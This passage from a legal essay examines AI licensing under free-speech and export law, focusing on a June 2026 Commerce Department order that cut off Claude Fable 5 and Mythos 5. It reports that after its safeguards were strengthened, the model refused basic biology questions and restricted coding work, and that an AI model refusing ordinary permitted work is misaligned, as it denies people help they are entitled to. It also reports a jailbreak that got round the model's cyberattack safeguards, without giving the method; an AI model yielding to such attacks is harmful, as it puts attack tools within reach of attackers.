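The computer scientist's run would use about one eighty-millionth of a 10^26 threshold, so she could start without asking anyone. She might need permission under a law based on what a model can do. Suppose her next experiment trains a small model to bluff at cards, because she wants to know how deception develops. If the law required a licence for any model that can deceive, she would need one because of the subject she was studying.

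Hamburger's complaint about review boards would apply to her almost unchanged. The choice of training data is the point of her experiment, she means to publish the results, and a tiny model that bluffs at cards endangers nobody. She could still lose, since a court might treat running the program as conduct, like mixing chemicals. But the government would find it very hard to explain what danger the licence was meant to prevent.

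The company's training run is harder to describe as expression because the same model will write code, operate other programs, answer questions about history and perhaps look for weaknesses in a bank's security. The company does make editorial choices in training the model, but an official could leave those alone and check only whether thieves could steal the weights, whether the company can stop the run, and how well the model can carry out a cyberattack. A licence limited to these matters would resemble the approval of a drug trial, and the company would probably lose a free-speech challenge to it.

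If the official also demanded politically balanced training data, the company should win on that point. A judge could strike out the condition and leave the rest of the licence in force.

The company might also care where it sued. In New Jersey, under the Third Circuit's test, it would have to explain how its training run expresses ideas, which could mean revealing secret data and methods. The first step would be easier in the Sixth Circuit, where *Junger* is still the law, although that case protected a professor who wanted to publish a program, not a company that wanted to run one.

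## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and the safeguards a licence needs

The federal government has already required a licence for a frontier model once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed one before any foreign national could use its two newest models. The order governed access to finished models and not training, but it shows how a licence for frontier AI can work when nobody has settled the procedure beforehand.

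### From release to shutdown

The White House had already controlled access to an Anthropic model without a formal order. In April Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems. When Anthropic wanted to include more companies, the White House refused, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal power to refuse, and wondered whether officials were worried about security or annoyed with the Europeans, who had been asking for access.

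On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This was a version of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he wrote that "until further notice" the company must apply for a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The restriction covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff.

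Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone that night. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them for dangerous abilities, lost access too, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

### What each side said had happened

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to Sacks, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order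 reluctantly after he refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak gave people access to a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Anthropic did not deny that someone had got round a safeguard. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. It had tested the safeguards with the government and others for thousands of hours before the release, and no tester had found a way to defeat them broadly. It also said that no company could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.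 According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claims that officials had explicitly approved the release. An official told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway.

Both accounts accept that a jailbreak existed, and Anthropic's statement does not contradict Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to withdraw the model. They disagree about how much harm the jailbreak could do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, said the government's response "seems way out of line", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But Anthropic had given her the report, and officials may have had other, unpublished evidence.

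### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one privately and without consulting the public. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that his order nevertheless covered every foreigner in the world, and that he did not explain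 what a foreign intelligence service could do with the models.

It is also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only the answer, not the weights. Export rules can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", but only if the company has "released" the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a question does not release the technology, since the department has long treated cloud computing as a service that its rules do not cover.

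The government's best reply is that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd if the possibility of copying were enough to bring a chatbot's answers under the rule but not object code.

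The law professor Alan Rozenshtein discusses another theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled cyber tool. This theory could cover dangerous answers, but it is a poor reason to cut off the whole model unless the safeguards cannot separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

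Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis for the order was at least plausible, although he notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law did not cover remote access, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt. The legal basis was stronger for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but Anthropic may have needed some of them to fix the problem.

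### The lawsuit and the withdrawal

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the order went beyond the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and broke the law on how agencies make decisions. The company asked the judge to set the order aside.

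Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. When reporters asked about it, the company referred them to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic had good reason to be polite, since it was negotiating with the officials who could restore its product.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable returned the next day. Legion then dropped its claims, as Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reports, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

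Ron Fouchier similarly lost his chance to challenge the Dutch export rule when he received his licence. American courts can also end a challenge this way. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot because the State Department had decided to stop refusing its licence applications.

Before it got its models back, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, complains that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

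Anthropic also strengthened Fable's safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users later reported that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work. The government did not dictate any of the model's answers, but its order seems to have changed what people could get the model to write.

### The order and the four safeguards

**A licence needs a published standard.** Nobody outside the government could tell why the order covered these two models and no others. On 18 June four House members, including the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

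The lack of a standard made the factual dispute almost impossible to settle. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards the government might have used. The first would restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. The second would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's point that rival models could find the same flaws is a strong defence under the first standard but almost irrelevant under the second. Hoefer notes that the government already tests frontier models but has not published which results lead to which restrictions.

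One safeguard is a deadline. The order had no end date, and export rules generally give officials 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president, five times as long as the order lasted. A company could lose most of a model's useful life while waiting for a decision.

**Access to a court.** Legion filed a lawsuit but might have struggled to win it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A judge could still hear a constitutional claim, or a claim that officials had gone far beyond their powers. Unlike a film censor after *Freedman*, the government did not have to go to court at any stage.

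The order put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to apply for permission and had received only spoken evidence of the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that no other agency had reviewed it and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, so Commerce could block two models worldwide more easily than it could have approved one foreign customer.

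### Whether the law required the safeguards

The order lacked a clear standard and a deadline, put the burden on the company, and left access to a court in doubt. If it did not restrain speech, most of this was probably lawful, and Anthropic and its customers would then have had to argue from the export statute, for example by claiming that Commerce had skipped a required public notice. If the order restrained speech without regard to its content, *Thomas* would require definite standards and effective court review. If officials restricted the models because of what they might write, the stricter rules in *Freedman* would apply.

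The speech claim is stronger against this order than it would be against a training licence, because the order stopped people from reading what a model writes. The order was also very broad. It cut off a student in Toronto who wanted help with a sonnet as well as an officer in a foreign intelligence service. The town of Griffin made a similar mistake when it tried to control litter by requiring permission to distribute any literature.

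The government could reasonably have answered that foreigners abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, and that the order did not forbid Americans to use the models. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. But the effect on Americans was the same as a ban, and an official who knows how a chatbot works could easily have foreseen it.

*Bernstein*, the withdrawn decision on encryption, is the closest precedent. The judges objected to the export licence partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The rules also had a 90-day limit, but it did not apply once an application reached the president, and courts could not review a final refusal. Much of that criticism applies to the Fable order, but a chatbot's answers may not count as expression in the way a mathematician's program does.

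Anthropic might have had a different First Amendment claim, for retaliation, that did not depend on whether a model is speech. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal court in California held in the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, but neither ruling concerned the export order.

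If officials had issued the export order to punish Anthropic for its views, it would have been unlawful even if access to Fable was not speech. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government did not plan similar controls on comparable models. This suggests retaliation but is far from proof. A published standard would have made it easier to tell whether the order was retaliatory.

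### The same test for the two bills

The table applies the test to the approval process in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and to the Commerce Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model.

| | Order of 12 June 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None that explained the choice of models | A list of forbidden abilities, some very broad | An imminent catastrophic risk, defined partly by numbers of casualties and cost |
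| Deadline | None for the order | None for writing the rules, while advanced development stops | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, unless renewed |
| Access to a court | Doubtful | The usual lawsuit against a federal agency, unless Congress rules it out | An expedited hearing, then a court |
| Burden of proof | On Anthropic | On the company that wants approval | On the Secretary |

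The Sanders and Casar bill at least tells companies in advance that they need permission. Its weakest point is delay. A company can ordinarily ask a judge to order a federal agency to make an overdue decision, though judges tend to be patient with agencies. A judge would find it much harder to hurry a department that is still hiring. Congress could set a date for the pause to end and a deadline for deciding each application. The Constitution might not require either, because the bill mainly restricts training, where the speech claim is weak.

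The FRONTIER Act does considerably better, but it would not necessarily have brought Fable back sooner. A provisional order under the Act could last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the order against Fable. A company would be better off under the Act if it won its hearing quickly, but worse off if it waited for the order to expire.

The main improvement is that the Secretary would have to justify the suspension. He might have found that difficult with Fable, because the bill's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but a person who tricks a model into finding software flaws is still directing it.

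But the bill rules out using other powers only when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and send another "is informed" letter, with none of the bill's safeguards. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit the export power itself.

### Informal control and a permanent law

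Rozenshtein thinks that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". Mowshowitz, who wrote before the Fable order, would accept a formal system limited to the largest models. He thinks informal control is worse because it favours well-connected companies and prevents anyone from planning. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute.

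The opposite worry is that a law would make the restraint permanent. Danielle Fong, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, predicts that this White House will take the power and a later one will regulate AI "forever after". An analyst at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, calls power of this kind "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". Their fear is reasonable, because a licensing department would have staff and a budget to defend, and the companies it had already approved might be happy for newcomers to face the same obstacles. The Fable order lasted 18 days, but review boards, which began in 1966 as a condition on government grants, still exist.

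But informal control can also last. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they don't join the voluntary review that President Trump set up in June. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. A customer who objected to that delay would probably have had no order to challenge.

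A statute would at least stay in force long enough for a judge to rule on it, and it could be temporary. England's Printing Act lapsed in 1695 because Parliament did not renew it. Congress could likewise make an AI licensing law expire after a few years unless both houses voted to renew it.
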